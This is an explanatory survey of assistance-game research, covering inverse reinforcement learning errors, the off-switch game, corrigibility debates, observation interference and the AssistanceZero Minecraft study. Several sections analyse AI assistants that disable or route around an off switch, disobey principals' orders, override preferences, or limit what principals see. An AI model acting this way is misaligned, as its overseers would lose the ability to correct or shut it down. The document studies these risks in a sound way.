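None of the standard models is robust to errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, except that a wrong discount factor is harmless in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. The person with the dial backwards is an example of the second kind of error, because they plan with the wrong transition probabilities.

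In these results, a nearly correct reward function counts as wrong, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. If the assistant assumes the person is noisily rational, the reward function it infers is guaranteed to be within ε of the true one exactly when the person always behaves as a noisily rational person would with some reward function within ε of it. Even a slight departure from noisily rational behaviour may therefore break the guarantee, unless the person acts as if pursuing a slightly different goal in a noisily rational way.

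Even very small differences in behaviour can provably mislead the assistant almost completely. This holds for any human model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward function, as it does under noisy rationality, provided that the possible goals include every reward function of some fixed size. For example, a person with a β of 1 who values coffee 0.01 more than tea will choose coffee 50.25 per cent of the time, and one with the opposite preference will choose it 49.75 per cent of the time. A slight habit of reaching to the left could therefore reverse the inferred preference. This error matters little if the person hardly cares which drink they get, but a person with a β of 0.01 who values coffee 1 more than tea chooses in the same proportions and cares a hundred times as much.

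An arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can also lead to a reward function about as far from the true one as an unrelated function would be. As with the kitchen table and the drinks machine, this happens because large bonuses and penalties that cancel exactly under one set of numbers no longer cancel under another.

These are all worst-case results, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee. Few people have enormous preferences about a kitchen table that exactly cancel out, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible goals may avoid some of the failures. The theorems rule out a general guarantee that a nearly correct human model gives a nearly correct goal, but they don't show how often real assistants make serious errors. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which wrong human models caused large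 errors and better models reduced them. However, Milli and Dragan showed that a model that predicts actions better can infer goals worse.

### When the principal does not know either

So far the principal has always known θ. But someone arranging a desk may have to try several layouts before they know which one they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models an assistant that helps a person who is still learning what they prefer.

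A *multi-armed bandit* is a standard problem named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown at first. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, based on the rewards they have seen.
2. The assistant sees the suggestion and pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the assistant pulled and what it paid. The assistant never sees the reward.

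If the person knew which arm was best and suggested it more often than any other, the assistant could always pull the arm the person had suggested most often. The expected total loss would then stay finite however long they played.

The main result is that this strategy can fail forever if the person is still learning. Suppose a familiar café is worth 0.5 a visit, and a new one is worth 1 on 80 per cent of visits and 0 on the rest. The person tries the new café, has a bad meal, and from then on asks for the familiar one because it has the better average so far. An assistant that settles ties in favour of the latest request will take them there every time, at an average loss of 0.3 a visit, because it treats requests that result from a single bad meal as evidence of a settled preference.

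A better assistant would sometimes take the person back to the new café. Chan and colleagues prove that if the person most often suggests the arm with the best average so far, some assistant can make the average loss per round approach zero. This assistant keeps trying every arm, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise pulls the arm suggested most often.

People who learn well alone are not always the easiest to help. Suppose a person repeats a choice that was just rewarded and switches at random after one that was not. Alone, this person never stops making bad choices. But if every reward is 0 or 1, the assistant can infer the last reward exactly from the person's next suggestion. The assistant can then do the learning, and the pair can perform as well as the best possible player who sees the rewards directly.

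Chan and colleagues then trained neural networks to assist simulated people over 50 rounds of a four-armed bandit task. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no assistance.

| How the simulated person chooses | Assistant has the right model | Assistant assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Best arm so far, with occasional random tries | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a reward, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
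| Each arm as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| A noisy preference for arms that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Close to the best possible strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Wrongly assuming that the person already knew did more harm than good in four cases out of five. An assistant trained for the person in the first row improved the results of everyone in the first four rows, so the model of how the person learns did not always have to be exact. The right model still led to a small loss in the last row because training was imperfect.

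All the learners were simple programs, and only what the players had learned carried over between rounds. In a 2026 retrospective, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan still agrees with the central idea that people often discover their preferences only by experience, and considers the failure of the "most suggested" assistant the main result. But he worries that the setting may be too simple to be interesting. He also says that it is far from obvious how to turn the idea into a practical algorithm, and that data from real people would have made the paper much stronger.

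### When the assistant changes the goal

In the bandit problem, the person's knowledge grows but their preferences stay the same. Real preferences can change, and the assistant itself may change them. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, observes them buying the products, and infers that they really like those products.

In one model, the assistant can either leave the person alone or override them, which makes them perfectly pursue a new goal that the assistant has picked. The resulting behaviour is equally consistent with a person who is still rational and now wants the new goal, and with one who still wants the old goal but has lost control of their actions. Behaviour alone therefore can't show whether the override helped or harmed the person.

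An assistant that is unsure may even prefer to override, because it can pick a goal that is very easy to satisfy. Suppose a person left alone would achieve 10 by their original goal. The assistant could instead make them want to stare at a screen saver. That is worth 200 if the new goal counts as theirs and 2 if only the old one does. If the assistant gives the new goal a 5 per cent chance of counting, overriding has an expected value of

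0.05 × 200 + 0.95 × 2 = 11.9

which is more than 10. Being certain of the old goal doesn't remove the temptation if the person pursues it imperfectly, since the assistant could gain by forcing them to pursue it perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose defining overriding as putting people in situations where their own behaviour serves their reward function badly. An assistant would already need to know the reward function to apply this definition. The definition also has no neutral starting point, so even failing to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding them. They acknowledge that their model does not yet capture ideas such as self-determination.

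In a CIRL game the goal is fixed by definition, so the assistant can't change it. An assistant built on that assumption could still change what a real person wants, and it would then treat their new behaviour as evidence of what they had wanted all along.

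## Does uncertainty about the goal make an assistant accept correction?

An assistant that misunderstands a person's goal can do less damage if that person can stop it. Researchers call a machine *corrigible* if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", a definition that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) takes from Nate Soares and others. But almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine asked to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off.

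Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues argued in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that uncertainty about the goal can give an assistant a reason to let itself be switched off. If the assistant's objective is to serve the principal, and the principal knows better than the assistant what that involves, then the principal's attempt to switch it off is evidence that it was about to do something wrong.

### Act, wait or switch off

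The game concerns a single action, which is worth U to the principal. The principal knows U, but the assistant has only a probability for each value U might have. The assistant moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the principal. The result is worth U.
- It can switch itself off. The result is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The principal then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches the assistant off, which is worth 0.

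Write π(U) for the probability that the principal lets an action of value U go ahead. Waiting then has an expected value of E[π(U)U]. If the assistant doesn't wait, the best it can expect is E[U] from acting or 0 from switching itself off, whichever is higher. Its incentive to wait is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the assistant thinks an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. A rational principal would allow the action only if it was worth +10, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, and Δ is 8 − 4 = 4.

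With a rational principal, Δ can never be negative. Such a principal allows good actions and stops bad ones, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0. That is never less than U or 0, so its average can't be less than E[U] or 0. Waiting is strictly better than both alternatives whenever the assistant gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, even if it is nearly certain. For example, if the action has a 99 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 1 per cent chance of being worth −20, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9.

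Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem about the *value of information*. By that theorem, free information never lowers a single decision-maker's expected reward, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. Here the information is the principal's decision, which shows whether U is positive or negative.

A switch that goes off at random gives the assistant no such incentive. If lightning shuts the assistant down half the time whatever U is, waiting in the example is worth half of 4, so acting at once is better. The same is true if the assistant models the principal as part of the environment, with a chance of pressing the switch that doesn't depend on U. Waiting can then at best equal the better of the other two options. The assistant therefore has an incentive to wait only if it is uncertain about what the principal wants and the principal's decisions depend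 on what the principal wants.

### How reliable the principal has to be

Real principals make mistakes. If the principal in the example makes the wrong decision at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4, the value of acting, as long as e is below 1/3. The limit tightens quickly as the assistant becomes more confident:

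| Assistant's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waits if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% |

Sometimes the assistant is right not to wait for a person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler's decisions would be close to random, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

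Their mathematical treatment of mistakes uses a noisily rational principal, who errs less often when more is at stake. In the example, with a β of 0.1, the principal would wrongly stop the good action 27 per cent of the time but wrongly allow the bad one only 12 per cent of the time. Waiting would be worth about 5.4. With a β of 0.05 it would be worth 3.9, slightly less than acting. If the assistant's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

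Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the probability of approval rises with the action's value, and a correction is a decision that overrides the assistant's best guess. The second term is the value that would be lost if corrections were random. The first term offsets this loss, and is larger if the assistant is less certain or the principal's decisions follow U more closely.

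Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the bell curve and the noisily rational rule, which they consider unrealistic in most cases. They showed that for any belief and any pattern of mistakes, the assistant's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the principal's reliability in each of those two cases. For the example, writing e₁ for the rate of wrongly stopping a good action and e₂ for the rate of wrongly allowing a bad one,

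value of waiting = 8 − 8e₁ − 4e₂

Waiting can be worse than acting only if the principal sometimes stops good actions. If the principal approves everything (e₁ = 0, e₂ = 1), waiting is worth 4, the same as acting. The assistant therefore has most reason to bypass a principal who is too cautious, but a designer may want that kind of principal in charge of an off switch.

Without the bell curve, more uncertainty also doesn't always strengthen the assistant's incentive to wait. An assistant may be very uncertain whether an action is worth 1 or 100, but if it is sure the action is good, it gains nothing by asking. Asking helps only if the assistant thinks the action might be harmful.

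Asking must also carry almost no penalty. Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the off-switch game's main results require feedback with no penalty, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). In the example, when the assistant is 99 per cent confident, even a perfect principal's answer is worth only 0.2, so acting is better if an interruption reduces the payoff by more than that.

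Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions the comparison with the value of information. He objects that an assistant might not value learning. The theorem covers agents that maximise expected value, but a machine could follow another rule. An assistant that judged each option by its worst possible outcome, for instance, would switch itself off in the example rather than consult a principal who might approve the bad action. He also objects that an assistant that does value learning might not be certain to learn the principal's actual preferences. Mistakes are one reason. Another is the inference ceiling in Lazarski and Fisac's building game, where the principal has no move that could show a literal assistant what they want.

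### After the assistant has learned

The table above also describes one assistant over time. As it learns about the goal, it moves down the rows, and the principal must be increasingly reliable for it to keep waiting. *The Off-Switch Game* covers only one decision and takes the assistant's uncertainty as given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that the assistant in that game never learns the principal's preferences.

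In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) added learning about the goal over repeated rounds. In each round, the principal orders an action, and the assistant either obeys or does something else. It learns about the goal only from the orders. They proved that the best assistant obeys every order if and only if the principal is perfectly rational. With any other principal, it sometimes disobeys, and on average it does better than an assistant that always obeys. Its obedience falls as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best. If 15 per cent of a principal's orders are mistakes, the assistant will eventually disobey that 15 per cent. The worse the principal's judgement, the more the assistant can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn.

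Milli and colleagues see this as an argument for some autonomy, provided that the assistant's model is right. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, has used the same tendency to argue against relying on uncertainty for safety. The essay *Problem of fully updated deference* begins with an assistant that considers three possible goals, so different that no single outcome serves them all. The assistant believes that people know which goal is right and will pursue it reasonably well without help.

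Suppose people have one of three equally likely goals. The assistant would achieve 10 by pursuing the right goal and 0 by pursuing a wrong one, and people on their own would achieve 7. Guessing the goal is then worth 3.3 on average, while letting people switch the assistant off is worth 7. If these are the only options, the assistant should accept being switched off, even though it is more capable than they are. But it could also stay on, watch people until it knew their goal, and then pursue that goal itself, for a value close to 10. Once it had learned everything it could, it would have no further reason to defer. If it could foresee this, it would have a reason to avoid being switched off now.

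The essay considers several ways to keep the assistant deferring to people and finds a problem with each. A designer could make the assistant believe that watching people would teach it nothing. But the assistant defers only because it believes that what people do depends on the right goal, so it can learn the goal by watching them. People's behaviour might instead suit all the remaining goals equally well and so not show which is right, but a more capable assistant could then probably find something that suits all of them better. Or the assistant could have doubts that no evidence could settle. It would then do best to pursue the average of the possible goals as if it were a fixed goal. Ramachandran and Amir proved this for an assistant with nothing more to learn.

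*The Off-Switch Game* contains a version of this objection. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list as an important limitation that pressing the switch is the assistant's only source of information about the goal. If it had other sources, they write, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act. In the running example, a source with an error rate of r is worth 8 − 12r and the principal is worth 8 − 12e. If consulting either one doesn't reduce the payoff, the assistant should prefer whichever makes fewer mistakes, even if the difference is small.

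They also give partial answers. They accept that an assistant that knows exactly what an action is worth will wait for the principal's decision only if the principal is perfectly rational. They don't find this surprising, because such an assistant should prevent a mistake it can recognise. They add that an off switch is still useful when the assistant knows the principal's goal perfectly, because the principal may know a fact about the world that the assistant doesn't. For example, an assistant may know that you want to be at the airport by noon but not know that the bridge is closed.

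"The Off-Switch Game" advises designers to represent the assistant's uncertainty accurately. Exaggerating it would make the assistant defer more but be less useful. In the paper's simulations, the assistant produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and making it more deferential sacrificed more value when it had more actions to choose from.

These answers work if the assistant's beliefs are accurate, and Yudkowsky doesn't dispute this in his essay. He grants that if designers knew how to give an assistant starting beliefs that would reliably lead it to the right goal, they could let it learn at any speed. But he argues that nobody knows how to do this, and that any beliefs we can write down today would probably lead to a goal far from the right one. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether an assistant that started with the wrong set of possibilities could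 still discover its mistake.

### Errors that the assistant cannot discover

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) is an outsider's account of the dispute between MIRI and Russell's group at Berkeley. It illustrates the worry with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The machine is unsure which colour that is, so it can learn about it from what people do. But it can't learn that they don't want the paperclips, because every goal it considers involves paperclips.

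Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a smaller numerical example. The principal's goal θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The assistant can take a safe action or a risky one, and the principal tells it which to take. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error in the reward function, turning 2 − 52θ into 2 + 52θ.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
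| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true reward | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty assistant sees it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty assistant is uncertain about θ and assigns the right probabilities to its values. But it ranks the risky action above the safe one for both values of θ, so no instruction can change its choice. If the principal tells it to stop, it can only conclude that the principal has made a mistake. In the 5 per cent of cases where the assistant is faulty and θ is 1, the principal loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no other case is worth more than 2, the principal would be better off without the assistant.

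Carey then adds an off switch that the principal can use after the risky choice but before the harm. The switch changes nothing if the assistant is free to ignore it. If the designers hard-code the assistant to obey the switch, the principal can order the safe action and shut the assistant down if it ignores the order. The average rises to 0.9, because the principal gets 1 from a working assistant and 0 from a faulty one. But the faulty assistant will take any route it can find to the harmful outcome that avoids the switch.

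Carey tries two repairs. The first gives the assistant a large reward for shutting down. This makes a faulty assistant stop, but it also makes a working one stop, so neither assistant is useful. The second gives the assistant exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on. This works if avoiding the switch would slightly reduce the assistant's reward, but fails if avoiding it would bring a small benefit, such as using the switch's parts for something else.

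The off-switch theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the assistant's beliefs about the reward are correct. Carey's example doesn't show how common such errors are, because Carey stipulates the 10 per cent. But it shows that one wrong sign can be enough to make an assistant reject correction, and Carey points out that a wrong prior or discount rate can have the same effect. A shutdown button is meant for when another part of the system has failed, so making it depend on all the other parts being correct is poor design.

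Milli and colleagues studied a milder error, in which the assistant has the wrong list of features that the principal might care about. An assistant with irrelevant features on its list obeys more than it should, but still does better in the end than one that always obeys. An assistant whose list is missing relevant features obeys too little and can do worse than one that always obeys. For example, an assistant that doesn't know noise matters may overrule a principal who asks for the slow, quiet blender, because it considers only the blender's slowness. Designers should therefore prefer a list with too many features to one with too few.

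The assistant can also test its own model. It obeys the first ten orders without question and checks whether it would have followed each one had it seen no others. A learner that picks whichever goal makes the order most probable should nearly always obey, so frequent disagreement suggests that its list of features is incomplete, and the assistant then keeps obeying. In simulations, this check recovered much of the lost reward when features were missing and did not reduce reward in the long run when none were.

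Carey replies that the check fails if the assistant perceives the world incorrectly. Suppose the principal can ask for a good action or a bad one, and the assistant can't tell them apart. It sees the principal order "the action" every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and then carries out the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the assistant will never do it.

Both sides recommend caution. Milli and colleagues say designers should ensure that assistants err on the side of obedience until models are better. Carey wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can override the rest of the system even if the prior and reward function are badly wrong. Carey also wants the system to have no incentive to remove the module and some small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks it is quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL, but does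 not give a design.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

*The Off-Switch Game* also assumes that the principal knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and keep the others: the players share a reward, the principal is rational, and feedback is free. In their main example, a principal wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system the computer has. The assistant has a program for the job and knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

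| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the principal learns nothing about the code from being asked. A principal with version 1.0 should refuse, since the average in its row is −1, and one with version 2.0 should agree. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The players do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The principal then knows that any question is about modern code, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the best the two can do, so a perfect assistant with a perfect principal will sometimes bypass the off switch.

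Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer with no loss if the principal's information includes everything relevant in the assistant's. If instead the assistant's information includes everything relevant in the principal's, the assistant never needs to defer. So the point about the closed bridge is correct but incomplete. The principal's private knowledge is a reason to defer, but the assistant's private knowledge is a reason not to, and a very capable assistant may have a lot of it.

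It would be natural to expect better-informed principals to get more deference, but this can go the other way. In a second version of the example there are three operating systems:

| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the principal can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask, and the average payoff is 1. If the principal can see the whole number, the assistant should run code A without asking and ask only about code B, which raises the average to 4/3. With the extra digit, the players can run the code in every case except the one that loses 5, but only if the principal can take a question to mean that the assistant has code B. Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less.

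Communication has similar effects. If the assistant can tell the principal everything it has seen, it can always defer without loss. If it can send only a limited number of different messages, allowing one more can turn an assistant that always asks into one that almost never does. More information or communication never lowers the players' best possible payoff. But the reward function that defines this payoff may leave out things people care about, so Garber and colleagues think designers may sometimes want to accept a lower payoff in exchange for more deference.

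The results about information also hold for a principal who infers nothing from being asked, which Garber and colleagues consider more realistic. With such a principal, extra information can even lower the payoff. Garber and colleagues don't know how often examples like these arise outside the theory, and their game lasts only one round.

### What the principal can see

A principal can correct only what they can judge, and the assistant's actions may affect what the principal sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study this in a general assistance game where each player sees only part of the world. The assistant fully shares the principal's goal, but it can still have a reason to give the principal a less informative view when it could provide a more informative one without giving anything up.

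One reason for the assistant to limit what the principal sees is to convey private information that it can't state directly. This reason disappears if the assistant has no private information or can communicate freely. The assistant may also learn more about the principal's preferences by changing what the principal seems to be choosing between. This is useful only if the principal picks whatever looks best at the moment, and is unnecessary if the principal plays optimally or both players can communicate freely.

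A noisily rational principal makes more mistakes when options are close in value. This creates a different problem, which can arise even when neither player has private information. Full details can make two options look closer in value than a summary would, so the assistant can sometimes improve the principal's choices by showing less. In simulations of a choice between five products, when the assistant had some private information and the principal chose almost at random, the assistant did best by leaving the principal only one product to choose, in effect making the decision itself. With more reliable principals, hiding too much removed information they could have used.

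Emmons and colleagues also prove that some optimal pair of policies always avoids interference if we judge the assistant's policy as a whole. A principal who knows the assistant's rule for leaving things out can also learn from what is missing. But real users rarely know an assistant's policy, and free communication is also unrealistic, since messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could tell users when they are limiting what users see, and let users override those limits.

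## How well does it work with real people, many possible goals and language models?

An assistant in the cooking games can keep a separate probability for each recipe because there are only a handful. Most real goals don't come from a short list. A person who wants help building a house could have any of an enormous number of houses in mind. Laidlaw and colleagues studied whether an assistance game with that many goals can be solved, and whether people would find the resulting assistant useful.

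### A house that only the principal can see

Their game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of cubes. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. The principal sees the house as a transparent blueprint laid over the world, but the assistant doesn't. Each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. There are over 20,000 possible actions, although only a small fraction are available at any moment. Blocks are unlimited, so the assistant can't help just by fetching materials, and the players can't send each other messages.

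The goal θ is the finished house. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while Laidlaw and colleagues say earlier work used fewer than 20 goals. The houses come from a collection made by people who could build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues held some back to test the assistant on houses it had never seen.

The reward for an action is the reduction in the number of steps needed to finish the house. Placing a correct block earns 1 and placing a wrong one loses 1. If the assistant thinks a block is correct with probability p, placing it has an expected immediate reward of

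p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is positive only if p is above one half. For some jobs, p passes one half early. For example, once the principal has marked the outline of a house, the assistant can dig the foundation knowing very little else about the design. Decorations require much more specific knowledge.

### Why trial and error taught the assistant to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO plays many games and makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. It doesn't plan ahead. Chan recalls in *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that PPO had found working assistants for the bandit problem. In Minecraft, PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint. Without the blueprint, the assistant it trained built none of the house on average.

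The formula above shows why. An untrained assistant places blocks more or less at random. If one block in twenty is correct, placing a block earns 2 × 0.05 − 1 = −0.9 on average, while doing nothing earns 0. Early in training, the assistant therefore mainly learns not to build, and if it stops building, it gets no more practice at it. The reward is also very noisy. Because the players share it, the assistant's score depends on the principal's moves as well as its own, and even a block that is 70 per cent likely to be correct loses a point three times in ten.

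Three changes helped a little: removing the network's memory, rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, and adding a training signal that encouraged correct blocks. With all three, the assistant built 7 per cent of the house. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous because, unlike a shared reward, it gives the assistant a reason to stop the principal from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

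### Predicting the house and the person separately

PPO has to learn both what the principal wants and what to do about it from the same noisy score. Laidlaw and colleagues designed AssistanceZero to separate the two. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with *Monte Carlo tree search*. The search simulates many possible continuations from the current position and concentrates on the promising ones. It needs the next state and the reward for each move. In chess, the rules supply both. In an assistance game, the next state also depends on what the principal does, and the reward depends on a goal the assistant can't see.

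AssistanceZero's network therefore makes four predictions from the history of play:

- which actions the assistant should consider
- how much reward is still to come
- which type of block belongs at each position in the finished house
- what the principal will do next

To simulate one step, the search picks a promising action for the assistant and samples an action for the principal from the predicted probabilities. It then computes the new state of the world and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted houses. The simulated actions are added to the history, so the network's prediction of the house changes as the search goes deeper. A plan can therefore take into account what the assistant will have learned by the time it acts.

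No computer could store a probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, so the network gives ten probabilities at each of the 1,100 positions, one for each block type and one for empty space. These 11,000 numbers leave out how blocks depend on each other, such as whether two walls have to match. That does little harm in this game because the reward counts blocks one at a time, so the expected reward for placing a block depends only on the probabilities at its position. If a principal cared mainly about matching walls, the assistant would need to represent these dependencies too.

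The simulator records the true house and the simulated principal's next action, so it can correct the assistant's predictions of both after every step, even if the assistant did nothing. The assistant can therefore learn to recognise houses before it can build them well.

The table shows the results over 1,000 games on new houses, with a simulated principal that imitates people:

| Assistant | House completed | Principal's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
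|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with the three changes | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Turning the search off after training made no difference, so the search helped by improving the network during training. Removing the network's memory reduced the assistant's share of the building to about zero, as expected if the assistant has to keep a belief about the goal. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues point out that there is no proof that the method plays optimally.

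The principal's policy is fixed, as in Fern and colleagues' model, so the simulated principal teaches the assistant only if the people it imitates did.

### Eight substitutes for a person

The method needs a simulated principal that behaves enough like a person to be worth practising with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such principals. Two were trained to earn as much reward as possible, one using PPO with a bonus for randomness, which makes it approximately noisily rational, and the other using AlphaZero.

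Three others are imitators, networks trained to predict what a person would do next. They learned from 18 recorded sessions in which five people built houses. In half of the sessions, an experienced player who couldn't see the blueprint helped. One imitator learned from the sessions with help, one from those without, and one from both.

The last three use a method called piKL to combine imitation with planning. Each starts from an imitator's predictions and runs a tree search, so it favours actions that a person would be likely to take and that help build the house.

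The table compares four of the eight models with real people building alone. The prediction error is the *cross entropy*, which is higher when a model gives lower probabilities to what people did.

| Simulated principal | Prediction error | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-maximising, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
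| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning, all sessions | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

If the errors use natural logarithms, as is usual, an error of 1.89 means that the model typically gave a person's actual action a probability of about 15 per cent, and an error of 12.23 means about one in 200,000. The reward-maximising models also build far faster than people do. The pure imitator predicts best but builds too slowly, probably because its small mistakes accumulate. Adding planning makes its predictions slightly worse but brings its building speed close to a person's.

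Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each simulated principal and tested each assistant with all eight principals. Imitation with planning produced the best assistants, and the reward-maximising models produced the worst. The model that best predicted actions therefore did not produce the best assistant. Similarly, Milli and Dragan proved that one model can predict actions better than another but infer goals worse.

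This is evidence against noisy rationality, the usual human model in this field, at least for predicting people's actions one block at a time. The evidence is limited because only one of the eight models was approximately noisily rational, and a version with more randomness or slower movements might do better. The tests also favoured assistants trained with imitators, since six of the eight simulated principals learned from the same 18 sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't have real people try the assistants trained with reward-maximising models.

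### Sixteen people and four kinds of help

The main comparison was between the assistant trained with the last model in the table and two assistants modelled on commercial ones. One of these two works like autocomplete for code. It learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions with the blueprint removed, and it acts only when it is confident about what the principal will do next. The other started from the same network and then learned to imitate the experienced player from the recorded sessions. This is *supervised fine-tuning*, a common step in training chatbots.

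| Assistant | Principal's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of a human helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

The simulated principal completed at least 90 per cent of the house on average in nearly every case, and AssistanceZero reduced the number of actions it needed by about 27 per cent. Part of the gap between the assistants may come from the amount of data, since the imitating assistant had only nine sessions of human help to learn from, while AssistanceZero could train in simulation for as long as its designers liked. But Laidlaw and colleagues did try 540 combinations of settings to make the imitator perform as well as possible.

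Sixteen people then took part in a study. Each received a different house and built it five times, once for practice and then alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player. The order varied, and the participants didn't know which kind of helper they had. They rated each one's helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Helper | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
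|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a human helper | 1.7 | 1.4–2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7–3.5 |
| Experienced human player | 4.0 | 3.5–4.5 |

People needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a detailed goal from a person's actions and act on it while the person is still working. But the study made the problem easier in two ways. The participants had a complete blueprint, so they never had to work out what they wanted or change their minds. Mistakes were also easy to fix, since anyone could remove a wrong block with a single action. An assistant that guesses wrong about an email or a payment may not get the chance to learn from a correction.

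### Making the crust before asking about the filling

Most chatbots learn what people want by a different method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare replies, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot is trained to produce replies that the model scores highly. Laidlaw and colleagues see two problems with this. People sometimes approve of replies that only look helpful, which rewards deception. RLHF also usually rates one reply at a time, which discourages chatbots from asking questions that would help later.

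"AssistanceZero: Scalably Solving Assistance Games" does not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, so the case for assistance over RLHF rests mainly on theory. The comparison would be hard to run because RLHF relies on people to judge which actions are more helpful. More than half of an assistant's actions in Minecraft are movements, and a person would struggle to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up.

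Shah, Freire and colleagues made that case in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Rohin Shah illustrated it on the podcast TalkRL with the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, but all three pies have the same crust. A sensible robot would make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her which filling she wants, and finish the pie.

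A system based on *reward learning* can't make this plan because it has two separate parts. One part infers what Alice wants, and the other acts on the result. The part that bakes can't ask questions. If the three fillings are equally likely, the robot can either guess and be right one time in three, or wait until Alice gets home and serve the pie late.

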